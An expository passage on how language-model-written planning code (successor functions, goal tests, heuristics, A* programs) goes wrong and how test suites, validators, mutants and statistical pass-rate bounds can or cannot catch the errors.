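An incomplete successor function can prevent an otherwise correct search from finding the optimal plan. For example, a programmer might forget the 3 in the coin problem with coins of 1, 3 and 4. For target 6, breadth-first search then reduces the remaining amount from 6 to 2, 1 and finally 0. The program returns the legal payment 4+1+1, which uses three coins, instead of 3+3, which uses two.

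The faulty program still finds optimal plans for targets 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9, but not for 3, 6, 7 and 10. A test can find the error without running a search by comparing one state's successors with a complete list. From 6, one coin should lead to 5, 3 and 2, but this program returns only 5 and 2.

GPT-4's program for the taxed coins has a less obvious version of this error. The puzzle gives a list of coins, some with the same value, and each coin can be used once. After choosing a coin, the program removes every coin of that value from the list. One printed instance has three coins worth 5, but the program can use only one of them.

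Suppose the coins are 5, 5, 3 and 7, the target is 10, and the tax is 1 on a 5 and 4 on a 3 or a 7. The optimal selection is 5+5, with a tax of 2, but the program returns 3+7, with a tax of 8. If the list contained only the two 5s, the program would find no selection, and even a test of the output format would fail. The error can therefore go unnoticed only when another, costlier selection exists. A good test is an instance whose optimal plan uses two equal coins.

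The goal test can also be too narrow. In the coloured-ball puzzle, each tube must end up with balls of a single colour, but any tube can hold any colour. GPT-4's program accepts only red in the first tube, green in the second and blue in the third. If the balls start out sorted in a different order, the optimal plan has no moves, but the program moves balls until they match this order. The final state still satisfies the real goal, so a plan validator accepts the plan. A test that starts from such a state would expose the error if it checks the number of moves.

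### Treating different states as the same

The record of visited states works only if the program can tell different states apart. Suppose a robot is in room X, next to a locked exit, and the key is in room K. Moving between X and K costs 1, and so does leaving through the exit with the key. A back staircase also leads from K to the outside, which costs 5 and needs no key. The optimal plan is to fetch the key, return to X and leave through the exit, at a cost of 3.

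Now suppose the program records only the room. It starts in X at a cost of 0 and reaches K at a cost of 1. The next move leads back to X, this time with the key, at a cost of 2. Since the record already contains X at a cost of 0, the program discards this state and takes the staircase, for a total cost of 6. If there were no staircase, the program would return no plan, which is much easier to notice than a costlier plan.

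GPT-4's program for the traffic puzzle can return a costlier plan because it checks for repeated states incorrectly. The route must pass through every district of the city, so a state should consist of the current square and the districts visited so far. The program keeps track of the districts but treats a state as repeated whenever the square is the same. It can therefore discard a route that has visited a district because a lower-cost route that missed that district reached the same square first. The program still returned an optimal plan on one of the hardest instances, where the error made no difference.

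Recording too much in a state is safer than recording too little. If the robot's program also recorded the number of moves made so far, it would treat two visits to room X with the key as different states whenever their move counts differed. The search would take longer, but it would not lose any plans.

To expose wrongly merged states, a test instance should have a place that the optimal plan reaches by a detour, for example to collect a key or visit a district, but that can be reached at lower cost without the detour. It should also have another way to complete the task, at a higher cost than the optimal plan, so that the program returns a plan instead of failing.

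### Adding up costs incorrectly

In six of the eleven programs that Borazjanizadeh and colleagues print, GPT-4 left the cost of the last action out of the f value, which determines the state the search expands next. Each program correctly calculates and stores the new state's cost, but when it puts that state in the queue, it adds the heuristic to the previous state's cost instead. The most similar examples in the prompt use the correct cost.

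On graph 1 with a heuristic of 0, both A and G enter the queue with priority 0. The program breaks ties by stored cost, so it expands A first. It then finds the better route to G and adds it to the queue with priority 1. But the direct route is still in the queue with priority 0, so the program selects it and returns a plan of cost 3.

If every action costs 1, this mistake lowers all priorities by the same amount and leaves the order of expansion unchanged. Four of the six programs are for puzzles of this kind. The same faulty line can cause suboptimal answers when costs vary, as they do in the other two programs, which are for the taxed coins and the city traffic. Passing tests on a sliding puzzle is therefore weak evidence that the search will find optimal plans if someone reuses it for a problem with unequal costs.

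In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek's first program assigned a cost of 1 to every move, although a diagonal move should cost √2. If the target is two squares to the right, moving right twice costs 2, while moving diagonally up and then diagonally down costs about 2.83. The program assigns both routes a cost of 2, so it may return either.

A test that reads the cost from the program's own output would get the expected value of 2 in both cases. The test must therefore recalculate the cost from the plan's actions, using a cost function written separately from the program. Chen and colleagues initially accepted a program if it produced a path with the right start and end that avoided the obstacles on at least one map, and allowed up to five attempts. DeepSeek's program could pass that check because its error affected only the path's length.

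### Algorithms that do not look for the cheapest plan

A program can also implement its algorithm correctly and still return suboptimal plans because it uses the wrong algorithm. For example, the depth-first searches that GPT-4 wrote for the pathfinding puzzles stop at the first route they find. Trying the directions in a different order can expose the problem. If the plan's cost changes, at least one of the plans was suboptimal.

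Depth-first search can find an optimal plan if it checks every plan and keeps the best one. GPT-4 tried this in one program for the city graph, where the route must visit two of the cities twice. But the search never entered a city a second time, so it found no valid routes, and the program crashed when it tried to select the shortest from an empty list.

Another option is IDA*, which repeats a depth-first search with an increasing limit on f. After each unsuccessful search, the new limit must be the smallest f value that exceeded the old one. On graph 1 with a heuristic of 0, the limits are 0, 1 and 2, and the third search finds the optimal plan. A programmer might raise the limit in larger steps to save time. If the limit goes from 0 to 5, the program returns the direct plan of cost 3 whenever it tries that action first.

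Some programs follow a fixed strategy instead of searching, as the greedy coin program does. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) evaluates programs that models wrote to produce plans for whole families of problems. On average, plans from the best GPT programs were 2.19 times as long as the optimal ones. The researchers did not expect optimal plans, so the extra length is a limitation of the method, not a coding error. It becomes a problem if a developer uses such a program and assumes that its plans are optimal because they are valid.

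### Errors in 50 of GPT-4's programs

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues examined 50 programs by hand. All of them came from A* prompting, so none had gone through the unit tests, and all had returned non-optimal answers. They covered three pathfinding problems and two puzzles. The researchers divided the work of writing an A* program into seven subtasks and recorded how often GPT-4's reasoning was right on each, ignoring simple coding errors.

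| Subtask | Correct in pathfinding programs | Correct in puzzle programs |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the start state | 47% | 100% |
| Encoding the goal state | 74% | 20% |
| Recording the path or actions | 13% | 70% |
| Deciding when to stop | 70% | 100% |
| Going through the successor states | 57% | 100% |
| Generating a new state | 87% | 100% |
| Choosing an admissible and consistent heuristic | 93% | 60% |

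The figures cover only failed programs, so they do not show how often GPT-4 makes each mistake overall. The sample is also small, and Borazjanizadeh and colleagues chose the five problems because A* prompting had helped least or most on them.

"Non-optimal" here includes incorrect answers. The most common mistake in pathfinding was to leave the starting square out of the returned route, which makes the answer incorrect even if the rest of the route is optimal. In the puzzles, the main mistake was using the wrong goal state, probably because SearchBench changes the usual goal. Each of these puzzles has only one goal arrangement, so a program that aims for a different one also returns an incorrect plan. A plan validator would catch both mistakes without needing the optimal cost.

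The three format tests in MSMT would not catch the missing starting square. All three printed pathfinding programs leave it out in the version that passed the tests. The new `initialize` functions that GPT-4 wrote for harder instances happened to correct this by putting the starting square back at the beginning of the route.

A plan validator would miss some of the less frequent mistakes. The heuristic was wrong in 40% of the puzzle programs, and 43% of the pathfinding programs did not go through the successor states correctly. A program with an overestimating heuristic or a missing successor can still return only valid plans, so finding these mistakes requires testing plan cost or the faulty function itself.

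## Testing the successor function, goal test and heuristic separately

A function written by a language model is easier to test when the rest of the program is code that people already trust. In *Thought of Search* (2024), Katz, Kokel and colleagues had GPT-4 write only a successor function and a goal test for each type of problem. A person who understood the problem read the code and told the model about any mistakes. A standard breadth-first or depth-first search then used the two functions to solve every instance. Because the model did not write the search itself, it could make errors only in the two functions and could not make the search stop too early or add up costs wrongly.

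Earlier methods called the model to generate the successors of each state during the search, which is slow and does not guarantee legal successors. One of the test problems was Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. Katz and colleagues estimated that solving 502 small instances by calling GPT-4 this way would take about 14 days and cost over $1,000. The fastest generated code solved all 502 in 0.56 seconds.

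Model-written code can also predict next states more accurately than the model itself. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares the two in a small simulated environment. Looking three steps ahead with the code scored 7.5 points, the same as looking ahead in the real environment. Looking two steps ahead with the model's own predictions scored 0, while random actions averaged 3.8. Some of the model's replies were unreadable and counted as no change, so wrong predictions may explain only part of that failure.

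### Thought of Search

Katz and colleagues generated five pairs of functions for each of four problems. The table gives the average number of requests GPT-4 needed, including the first.

| Problem | Instances | Requests for the successor function | Requests for the goal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 1,362 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Mini crosswords (5 × 5 letters) | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
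| PrOntoQA (deriving a fact from rules) | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The reported accuracy is 100% for every pair of functions. In the 24 Game, the search found a solution for 1,361 of the 1,362 instances and reported that the other had none.

Correct functions guarantee 100% accuracy if the search has enough time and memory. Katz and colleagues point out that functions can reach 100% accuracy and still be incorrect, because the tested instances may not include the special case on which the code fails. The 24 Game functions they print contain two such errors.

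When the printed successor function subtracts two numbers, it keeps only the positive difference. From [6, 4] it returns [2] but not the equally legal [-2], so it is incomplete. But this omission never makes a solvable instance with target 24 unsolvable. In any route to 24 that passes through negative numbers, each intermediate result can be replaced with its absolute value. This works because the absolute value of x × y or x / y is the product or quotient of |x| and |y|, and the absolute value of x + y or x − y is either their sum or the positive difference between them. A route of the same length without negative numbers therefore always exists, and no instance with target 24 can reveal the omission. With a negative target, a search using this function would never find a solution.

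The second example is in the goal test, which accepts a single number only if it equals 24 exactly. The only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 / (3 − 8/3). Python rounds 8/3, so the result is 23.99999999999999. The goal test rejects it, and the search reports that this instance has no solution. A plan validator cannot catch the error, because there is no plan to check.

### Replacing the human with tests

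*Automating Thought of Search* (Cao et al.) describes AutoToS, a system that replaces the person's corrections with feedback from unit tests. It works in four steps.

1. The model writes a successor function and a goal test.
2. The system runs the goal test on states whose status it knows. In the 24 Game, [24] is a goal, while [], [3], [24, 1], [1, 6, 4] and [1, 1, 4, 6] are not.
3. The system runs a search with both functions on a few small instances. It reports an error if a function takes longer than one second, if the successor function changes the state it received, or if the search stops in a state that is not a goal. It can also apply a partial soundness test to each transition.
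4. As an option, the system checks that the successor function returns certain known successors. From [6, 6, 6, 6], for example, it should return [1, 6, 6], [6, 6, 12], [0, 6, 6] and [6, 6, 36].

When a test fails, the system gives the model the state and the wrong or missing output, and asks it to explain the mistake and rewrite the function. The system then reruns the relevant tests on the new version. It calls the model at most ten times per function.

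Checking whether the input has changed catches a common Python mistake, which is making only a shallow copy of a state. The lists inside a shallow copy are still the original lists, so moving a block in the new state also moves it in the old one.

A partial soundness test is a quick condition that every legal transition meets, though some illegal ones may meet it as well. Cao and colleagues used one for each problem:

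| Problem | Condition |
|---|---|
| 24 Game | The new state has exactly one number fewer |
| Blocksworld | The number of blocks with nothing on top equals the number standing on the table |
| Mini crosswords | The step fills in at most five letters, and the number of empty squares does not grow |
| PrOntoQA | The step adds exactly one fact |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto marked squares) | The player and the boxes are all on different squares |

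Cao and colleagues tested five models on these five problems, with five runs for each setting, and validated every answer. Blocksworld and Sokoban have descriptions in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard formal language for planning problems, so an existing plan validator, VAL, could check those plans. Plan length matters in these two problems, so an answer also had to be optimal. The researchers left out large instances so that failures would come from wrong code rather than a lack of time.

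Automatic feedback took about as many calls as human feedback. GPT-4o with automatic feedback averaged between 2.0 and 5.8 calls per problem, where two is the minimum, compared with 2.2 to 3.8 for GPT-4 with human feedback.

### Accuracy after passing every test

Cao and colleagues report both the accuracy of the best of the five runs and the mean accuracy. The best run reached 100% for nearly every model and problem, which is the basis for the paper's claim of 100% accuracy on all five problems. The mean is a better guide to the accuracy of a program that has just passed its tests, because it includes every run that reached that stage. The two figures differ widely in Sokoban.

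| Model | Best run, no partial soundness test | Mean, no partial soundness test | Best run, with the test | Mean, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-CoderV2 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 73% |

DeepSeek-CoderV2's five programs solved 20% of the 11 Sokoban instances on average, so one program must have solved them all and the other four none. All five had passed the goal tests, the search checks and the test of known successors. GPT-4o's programs solved 76% of the instances on average, although the best one solved them all.

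Cao and colleagues argue that a validator lets a developer choose the best of five programs. A validator can identify programs that return illegal plans, but to recognise a program whose plans are legal but too long, the developer also has to know the optimal costs.

The partial soundness test helped four of the five models in Sokoban. Llama 3.1 405B did worse with the test, but a single failed program can lower a mean over five runs by 20 percentage points, so this drop could easily be due to chance. On the 24 Game and PrOntoQA, every model had a mean of 100% once all the tests passed. On Blocksworld, the two Llama models ended with means between 79% and 89%.

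These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the tests would still not catch them.

### Mistakes that the tests missed

In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a function that checked whether a square was free by looking only for walls. The player could therefore walk onto a box or push one box onto another. Without the partial soundness test, the program passed all the other tests, so the model received no feedback to correct it, and the program's accuracy was zero. The partial soundness test would have found the error as soon as the search generated a state with two objects on the same square.

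Code for the 24 Game had a mistake similar to the one in GPT-4's taxed-coin program, which removed all coins of equal value at once. After combining two numbers, the code kept only the numbers that differed from both of them. From [1, 1, 4, 6], adding 1 and 4 should leave [1, 5, 6], but the code returned [6, 5] because it also dropped the second 1. The test of known successors eventually led the models to fix this.

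The Blocksworld code from three models had a bug that is harder to catch. It did not check that the arm was empty before taking a block off another block. If the arm is holding block A and takes B off C, the code records that the arm now holds B, and A disappears from the state. Breadth-first search may return plans that include this illegal move, because they are shorter without the action of putting A down. On some instances this never happens, but on others the program returns illegal plans.

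The partial soundness test for Blocksworld cannot detect the missing block. While the arm holds A, A is neither on the table nor at the top of a stack. If A disappears, each remaining stack still has one top block and one bottom block, so the two counts agree. Cao and colleagues say that later feedback often fixed the error, but some programs may have kept it. That would be consistent with the Llama models' lower Blocksworld scores. A test that counts all the blocks, including the one in the arm, would detect the missing block.

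Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a program that passes every test may still be unsound or incomplete, because the tests may not cover the relevant cases. They also have no guarantee that the code improves from one version to the next. *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026), a position paper by Katz, Kokel and colleagues, adds that AutoToS accepts each new version without comparing it with the alternatives. It also notes that people still choose what a state contains. If they leave out something important, such as whether the robot has the key, no one can write a correct successor function.

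### Unsound and incomplete successor functions

The Sokoban program with zero accuracy would have done little harm if its user had validated the plans, since the validator rejected all of them. An incomplete successor function is more dangerous because the plans it leads to are legal, so a validator would accept them.

Let C* be the optimal cost of an instance, and let C be the cost of the plan that an optimal search algorithm returns when it uses the model's functions.

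- If the successor function and the goal test are complete, the search considers every real plan, so C ≤ C*.
- If both functions are sound, the search considers only real plans, so C ≥ C*.

A validator can replace the second condition. If it accepts the returned plan, the plan solves the actual problem and therefore costs at least C*, even if the functions are unsound elsewhere. If both functions are also complete and the search algorithm is optimal, then C = C*, so any plan that passes validation is optimal.

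In the earlier example with coins 1, 3 and 4 and target 6, suppose the successor function wrongly allows a coin worth 5. Breadth-first search then returns either 3+3 or 5+1. The validator accepts 3+3, which is optimal, and rejects 5+1. If the function instead omits the 3, the search returns 4+1+1, which the validator accepts even though it uses more coins than necessary.

No similarly simple check can make up for an incomplete successor function. *Thought of Search* (Katz and colleagues) observes that checking that a plan is optimal is as hard as finding an optimal one. A developer can still test the successor function directly. AutoToS does this in step 4, an optional step that Cao and colleagues include mainly because an incomplete function may prevent the search from finding any solution. For Blocksworld and Sokoban, the step used only two or three invented states per test, and a test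 finds a missing action only if one of the chosen states allows that action.

Recorded behaviour can supply further test cases with little effort. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) has a model write the rules of a game as code and generates unit tests from records of earlier play. Each recorded move is used to test whether the code produces the right next state and the right set of legal actions. The model revises its code until all the tests pass or its budget runs out.

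Such records can only test rules that came up during play. According to *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), if a rule affects a fraction r of transitions, N independently sampled transitions all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. For a rule that affects 1% of transitions, a sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 misses it about 5% of the time. Including the rule in the sample may not be enough either. When a game's description omitted a rule, the models in that study did not infer it, even from examples that demonstrated it.

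### Testing a heuristic for a property

A heuristic cannot make a plan illegal if the planner generates the successors itself, so researchers often judge a heuristic by how many instances it helps to solve. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) takes this approach. A model writes 25 heuristics for a type of problem, and the system keeps the one that solves the most training instances. The score gives the model no information about why the other heuristics failed.

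In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) replaced the score with a property that a program can check. They wanted heuristics that work with hill climbing, which always moves to a successor with a lower heuristic value and never goes back. It needs very little memory but gets stuck in any state where no successor has a lower value.

The property they check is called "direct". It concerns the states that can be reached from the start by steps that each lower the heuristic value. The heuristic is direct if a goal can be reached from each of these states, and each one that is not a goal has a successor with a lower value. Hill climbing then always reaches a goal, because the value falls at each step and there are only finitely many states.

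The repair loop works as follows.

1. The model writes a heuristic in Python.
2. A checker runs a depth-first search on each training instance, following only the steps that lower the heuristic value.
3. If the checker reaches a non-goal state with no lower-valued successor, it stops. This state is a counterexample.
4. The model receives the state, its value, its successors and their values, along with all earlier attempts, and writes a new heuristic. The loop allows up to ten rounds.

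One of the counterexamples comes from Blocksworld. Block 1 is on block 2 and block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. The first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, so the start state had a value of 4. Each of the two blocks is in the other's way, but the heuristic added a penalty for this only once the arm had picked one up. Both possible first actions therefore raised the value to 5, so hill climbing could not begin. The final version also applied the penalty in the start state, so the value fell from 6 to 5 after either action.

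Pereira and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro on ten problem types from a 2023 planning competition, with three runs for each. Most of the 900 test instances were much larger than the training instances. The table includes greedy best-first search, which always expands the open state with the lowest heuristic value but can return to other states when it gets stuck.

| Heuristic | Search method | Instances solved, out of 900 |
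|---|---|---|
| Direct, from the repair loop | Hill climbing | 623.3 |
| Best of 25 by instances solved | Greedy best-first search | 573 |
| Best of 25 by instances solved | Hill climbing | 430 |
| Repair loop with feedback on unsolved instances | Greedy best-first search | 572.7 |
| Repair loop with feedback on unsolved instances | Hill climbing | 412.3 |
| FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic | Greedy best-first search | 298 |

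The fourth and fifth rows come from a control experiment that kept the loop but replaced the counterexamples with reports of which instance the heuristic had failed to solve. The resulting heuristics did much worse with hill climbing, so the improvement comes from the property and its counterexamples, not just from several rounds.

The loop also needed fewer heuristics, an average of 3.4 per run instead of 25, and evaluating them took 10.75 minutes per problem type instead of 206 CPU-hours. Sokoban was the hardest, with an average of nine attempts.

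Passing the check does not guarantee that a heuristic is direct on the training instances. The number of value-lowering paths can grow exponentially, so the checker runs for at most 30 seconds on each instance. If it finds no counterexample in that time, it counts the heuristic as direct on that instance, whether it covered every relevant state or ran out of time.

On the test instances, hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 runs. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are effectively direct on these instances too. But about 830 runs reached the time limit without finding a plan. Hill climbing also follows only one path, so it cannot detect violations elsewhere. The result is good evidence that hill climbing rarely gets stuck with these heuristics in practice, but does not establish that they are direct.

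Pereira and colleagues wanted plans of any length, and a heuristic can be direct on every instance and still lead to suboptimal plans. In the coin problem, the amount left is such a heuristic, since every coin lowers it. From 6, hill climbing that picks the lowest value pays 4+1+1, as the greedy program does.

Even a heuristic that guarantees optimal plans with A* can fail the check. For these coins, the amount left divided by 4, rounded up, is admissible. Handing over a 4 in state 6 lowers its value from 2 to 1, but the only successor of state 2 is state 1, which also has a value of 1. The checker would report state 2 as a counterexample and prompt the model to replace a heuristic suitable for A*.

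If plans must be optimal, the same kind of loop could check whether the heuristic is consistent. For the amount-left heuristic, the checker could report that the value falls by 4 from state 6 to state 2, although the action costs only 1. If it found no violation on any transition reachable from the start, and every goal had a value of 0, the heuristic would be admissible throughout that instance. The developer needs a proof to show this for all instances. The checker would also need a complete successor function, because it cannot examine a transition that the function leaves out.

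### Policies that can choose only legal actions

A developer can also avoid unsound successor functions by not letting the model write one. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write policies, which are programs that choose the next action in each state without searching. The planner works out the legal actions from the PDDL description and gives the policy that list. If the policy chooses anything else, the planner picks a legal action at random. The planner returns a plan only after reaching a goal.

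Every plan it returns is therefore legal and reaches the goal, however bad the policy is. This guarantee applies to the whole method, including on untested instances. However, the policy may loop forever without finding a plan. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (September 2026) reported model-written programs with machine-checked proofs that they always find a plan, for 12 of 13 problem types.

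Chen, Zenn and colleagues tested their policies on the same ten problem types as the direct heuristics, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini Flash models. The policies solved 563 of 900 instances, while LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner, solved 557. The policies solved all 90 instances of each of six problem types but none in Sokoban or Floortile, a puzzle about painting a floor.

The plans were sometimes very long, with costs up to 100 times those of LAMA's plans on several delivery problems, partly because the policies sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones. The developers had each of the three models write ten policies for each problem type and kept the one that scored best for solving small training instances quickly, without considering plan cost.

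The guarantee also depends on the PDDL description, which Chen, Zenn and colleagues took as given. Other researchers use language models to write the description too. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz and colleagues note that such systems typically check only that the description is valid and solvable, and rarely check for errors such as a missing precondition. If a Blocksworld description does not require an empty arm for picking up a block, the planner will include illegal actions in the policy's options, and a validator that uses the same description will accept the resulting plans.

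## Choosing test instances, and what a passed suite implies

A test that compares a plan's cost with the optimum can still miss a faulty program, because most faults in search code affect only some instances. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the greedy program uses too many coins for target 6 but not for any smaller target. The chosen instances therefore determine which faults a suite can find and limit what a developer can conclude when a program passes.

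### Instances that hide costlier plans

A cost comparison can reveal a suboptimal plan only if the instance has at least two plans with different costs. Targets 1 and 2 in the coin problem do not meet this condition because each has only one payment. In the 24 Game, every action replaces two numbers with one, so every solution has three actions. If each action costs 1, every solution is optimal, and testing a search algorithm on this game cannot show whether it minimizes cost.

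Small instances often have suboptimal plans, but a faulty program has few chances to choose one. For example, a target of 5 can be made as 3+1+1, but the greedy program chooses 4+1, which uses fewer coins.

One advantage of small instances is that a developer can often test all of them. Ten tests cover every target from 1 to 10, and the greedy program fails two of them. With coins of 1, 100 and 101, however, the developer would have to go as far as target 200 to see the program fail.

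Equal action costs hide several other faults, such as stopping as soon as the search generates a goal. Random costs can expose these faults, but how often they do depends on the range. In graph 1 from the discussion of coding errors, the heuristic that overestimates at A leads to a suboptimal plan only when the direct action costs more than 2 and at most 6. Drawing a whole-number cost for this action from 1 to 10 exposes the fault 40% of the time, but drawing it from 1 to 100 exposes it only 4% of the time. With the wider range, ten random instances all miss the fault about two times in three.

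### Where test instances come from

**Hand-written cases** can each test for one well-known fault, as graph 1 does for early stopping. They are small and easy to understand, but they cover only the faults their author thought of.

*From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic et al., 2025) describes a bug in code that turns text into a number, taken from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. The correct fix returns a decimal type if the text contains a decimal point and a whole-number type otherwise. The relevant tests used only 4.5, so they accepted a model's patch that always returned the decimal type. A test with the input 4 could have exposed the error.

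Language models can write such cases too. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by a Qwen3 model. On average, a test rejected 37% of the generated programs, but the tests split into ones that most programs passed and ones that most programs failed. Passing a large suite of mostly easier tests would provide little evidence that a program is correct. The harder tests can be more informative if their expected answers are right.

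**Random generators.** A short program can produce thousands of random instances. These tend to expose faults that affect a large share of instances, but they often miss faults that need a rare combination. GPT-4's program for the taxed coins fails only if the best selection uses two coins of equal value. If a generator draws five coin values from 1 to 1,000, the chance that at least two are equal is about 1%, compared with about 70% if it draws them from 1 to 10.

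The generator must also produce legal instances. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with machine-checked solutions, required a proof that each generator's output always meets the problem's input conditions. Its random and adversarial generators produced an average of 246 tests per problem, which together ran 99.6% of the lines in the correct programs. Running every line is useful, but it can still miss a bug. The coin targets 1 to 5 run every line of the greedy program, and it passes on all of them.

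**Adversarial generators** deliberately produce awkward instances. For search code, a generator could put a key in a side room, or vary the cost of a direct action around the point where the action and a longer route are equally good. These generators can find faults that random instances rarely reveal, but someone still has to guess what kind of instance will cause trouble.

*How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways for models to produce tests. When Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote inputs and expected outputs directly, its valid tests rejected 19% of a selected set of wrong programs. When it wrote generators for random and edge-case inputs, and a known correct program supplied the outputs, the tests rejected 58%. The correct program probably accounts for much of the gain, because the tests again rejected only 19% in a third method, where the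 model wrote both a generator and a simple program to compute the outputs.

A developer can find good test instances by using mutants, which are copies of a correct program with a small deliberate fault. Mutants of a working A* program could omit one action, never reopen a state or double the heuristic. The developer runs the original and the mutants on many instances and keeps those where their plans differ in cost. These instances are good tests for the same faults in other programs.

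Standard mutation tools make simple changes, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. According to *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), the default changes in two common tools cover only 10 of the 23 kinds of bug it lists. To get a wider range of faults, Xie and colleagues also asked a language model for plausible but flawed versions of each program and kept those that passed some but not all of the tests.

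Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and no general procedure can identify them all. For example, stopping early can be harmless when every action costs 1. So if a mutant survives every test, the tests may be weak, or the change may be harmless on this kind of problem.

Programming contests have large archives of wrong programs containing mistakes that people really made. A developer of search code can build a similar archive by saving each model-written program found to return suboptimal plans, and can then judge new tests by how many of these programs they reject. But an archive may contain hundreds of versions of one common mistake and only a single example of a rare one.

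### Choosing tests by matrix rank

Luo and colleagues deal with this repetition by arranging the archive as a matrix. Each row is a wrong program, each column is a test, and a 1 means the program fails the test. Here is a small matrix for the coin problem, in which each test compares the number of coins with the optimum.

| Program | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 6 | Target 7 | Target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
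| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Optimal search without the 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimal search without the 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The column for target 7 is the sum of the columns for 3 and 4, and the column for 10 is the sum of those for 4 and 6. None of the columns for 3, 4 and 6 is a weighted sum of the other two. The matrix therefore has rank 3, since rank is the largest number of columns that are independent in this sense.

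Any program in the table that passed targets 3, 4 and 6 would have a 0 in all three columns. Its entries for 7 and 10 are sums of those zeros, so it would pass these targets too. The three tests therefore reject every program that the full set rejects. In general, the rank is an upper bound on the number of tests needed. Here one is enough, because target 10 alone rejects all three programs.

This guarantee covers only the programs in the matrix. A search that omits the 1 passes all five tests, because it can pay 10 as 4+3+3, but it finds no payment for 1, 2 or 5.

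Luo and colleagues also used the rank to decide how many wrong programs to keep for each problem, and chose programs whose failures overlapped as little as possible. Their benchmark, TC-Bench, has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs, less than 2% of the submissions they started with. On a sample of 100 problems, one method's tests rejected nearly all the wrong programs in the full archive but only a little over half of those in TC-Bench. Across the whole benchmark, even the tests from the best combination of model and method rejected only 63% of the wrong programs.

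### What a run of passes says about the failure rate

Suppose a developer draws test instances at random and independently, and a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction q of the instances the generator can produce. The program passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a program passes n tests with no failures, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. One hundred passes give a bound of about 3%, and 300 give about 1%. A bound of one in a million would require about three million passes.

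The greedy coin program fails on 249 of the targets from 1 to 1,000. If the developer draws ten targets at random from this range, the program passes them all only 5.7% of the time. With 30 targets, it passes them all about once in 5,000 attempts. A few dozen random tests with the right oracle will therefore find this fault almost every time.

If the developer instead draws 300 targets from 1 to 5, with repeats, the program passes every test. The 1% bound holds for targets from 1 to 5, where the failure rate is zero, but it does not apply to the range up to 1,000, where the program fails on about a quarter of targets. The repeated tests add no information, because testing each of the five targets once would have shown that the program is correct on all of them.

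The same problem arises when a developer tests a planner on small maps and then uses it on large ones, because the bound applies only to instances drawn in the same way as the tests. The tests must also be independent, so a hundred slightly altered copies of one map are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate maps.

Finally, the developer must choose the program before drawing the tests. Suppose a model writes 13 programs, each of which fails on 25% of instances, and each program is run on ten new random tests. Any one program passes all ten with probability 0.75^10, or 5.6%, but the chance that at least one of the 13 does is 53%. Reporting the bound for the program that passed as if it were the only one would be misleading. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen program again on new instances.

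### How many accepted programs are correct

A developer who accepts a program because it passed wants to know how likely it is to be correct. The answer depends on the tests and on the programs that the model writes. Let p be the share of the model's programs that are correct, and let b be the chance that a wrong program passes. If correct programs always pass, then

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)b).

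Suppose a fraction p = 0.2 of the generated programs are correct, and a fraction b = 0.25 of the wrong ones pass the suite. Out of 100 programs, all 20 correct ones pass, and so do 20 of the 80 wrong ones. Half of the 40 accepted programs are therefore wrong, even though the suite rejects three quarters of the wrong programs.

More tests help if they lower b, the chance that a wrong program passes. If every wrong program is like the greedy one and fails on a quarter of large targets, five random large targets give b = 0.75^5, or about 0.24, and about 51% of accepted programs are correct. Ten targets lower b to 0.056 and raise that share to about 82%, and 20 targets raise it to 99%. Tests on targets 1 to 5 leave b at 1, so the share stays at 20% however many times the developer runs them.

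### Retrying until a program passes

It may seem that a developer can make up for weak tests by asking the model for more programs. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this case. Let s be the chance that a single program passes, whether or not it is correct. If correct programs always pass, and up to N independent attempts are available, the chance of ending up with a correct accepted program is

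(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = p + (1 − p)b.

The factor on the right is the chance that at least one program passes. The factor on the left, p/s, is the share of passing programs that are correct, and it does not depend on N. With p = 0.2 and b = 0.25, s is 0.4, which gives the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Some program passes | The accepted program exists and is correct | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
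|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 39.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 49.7% | 50% |

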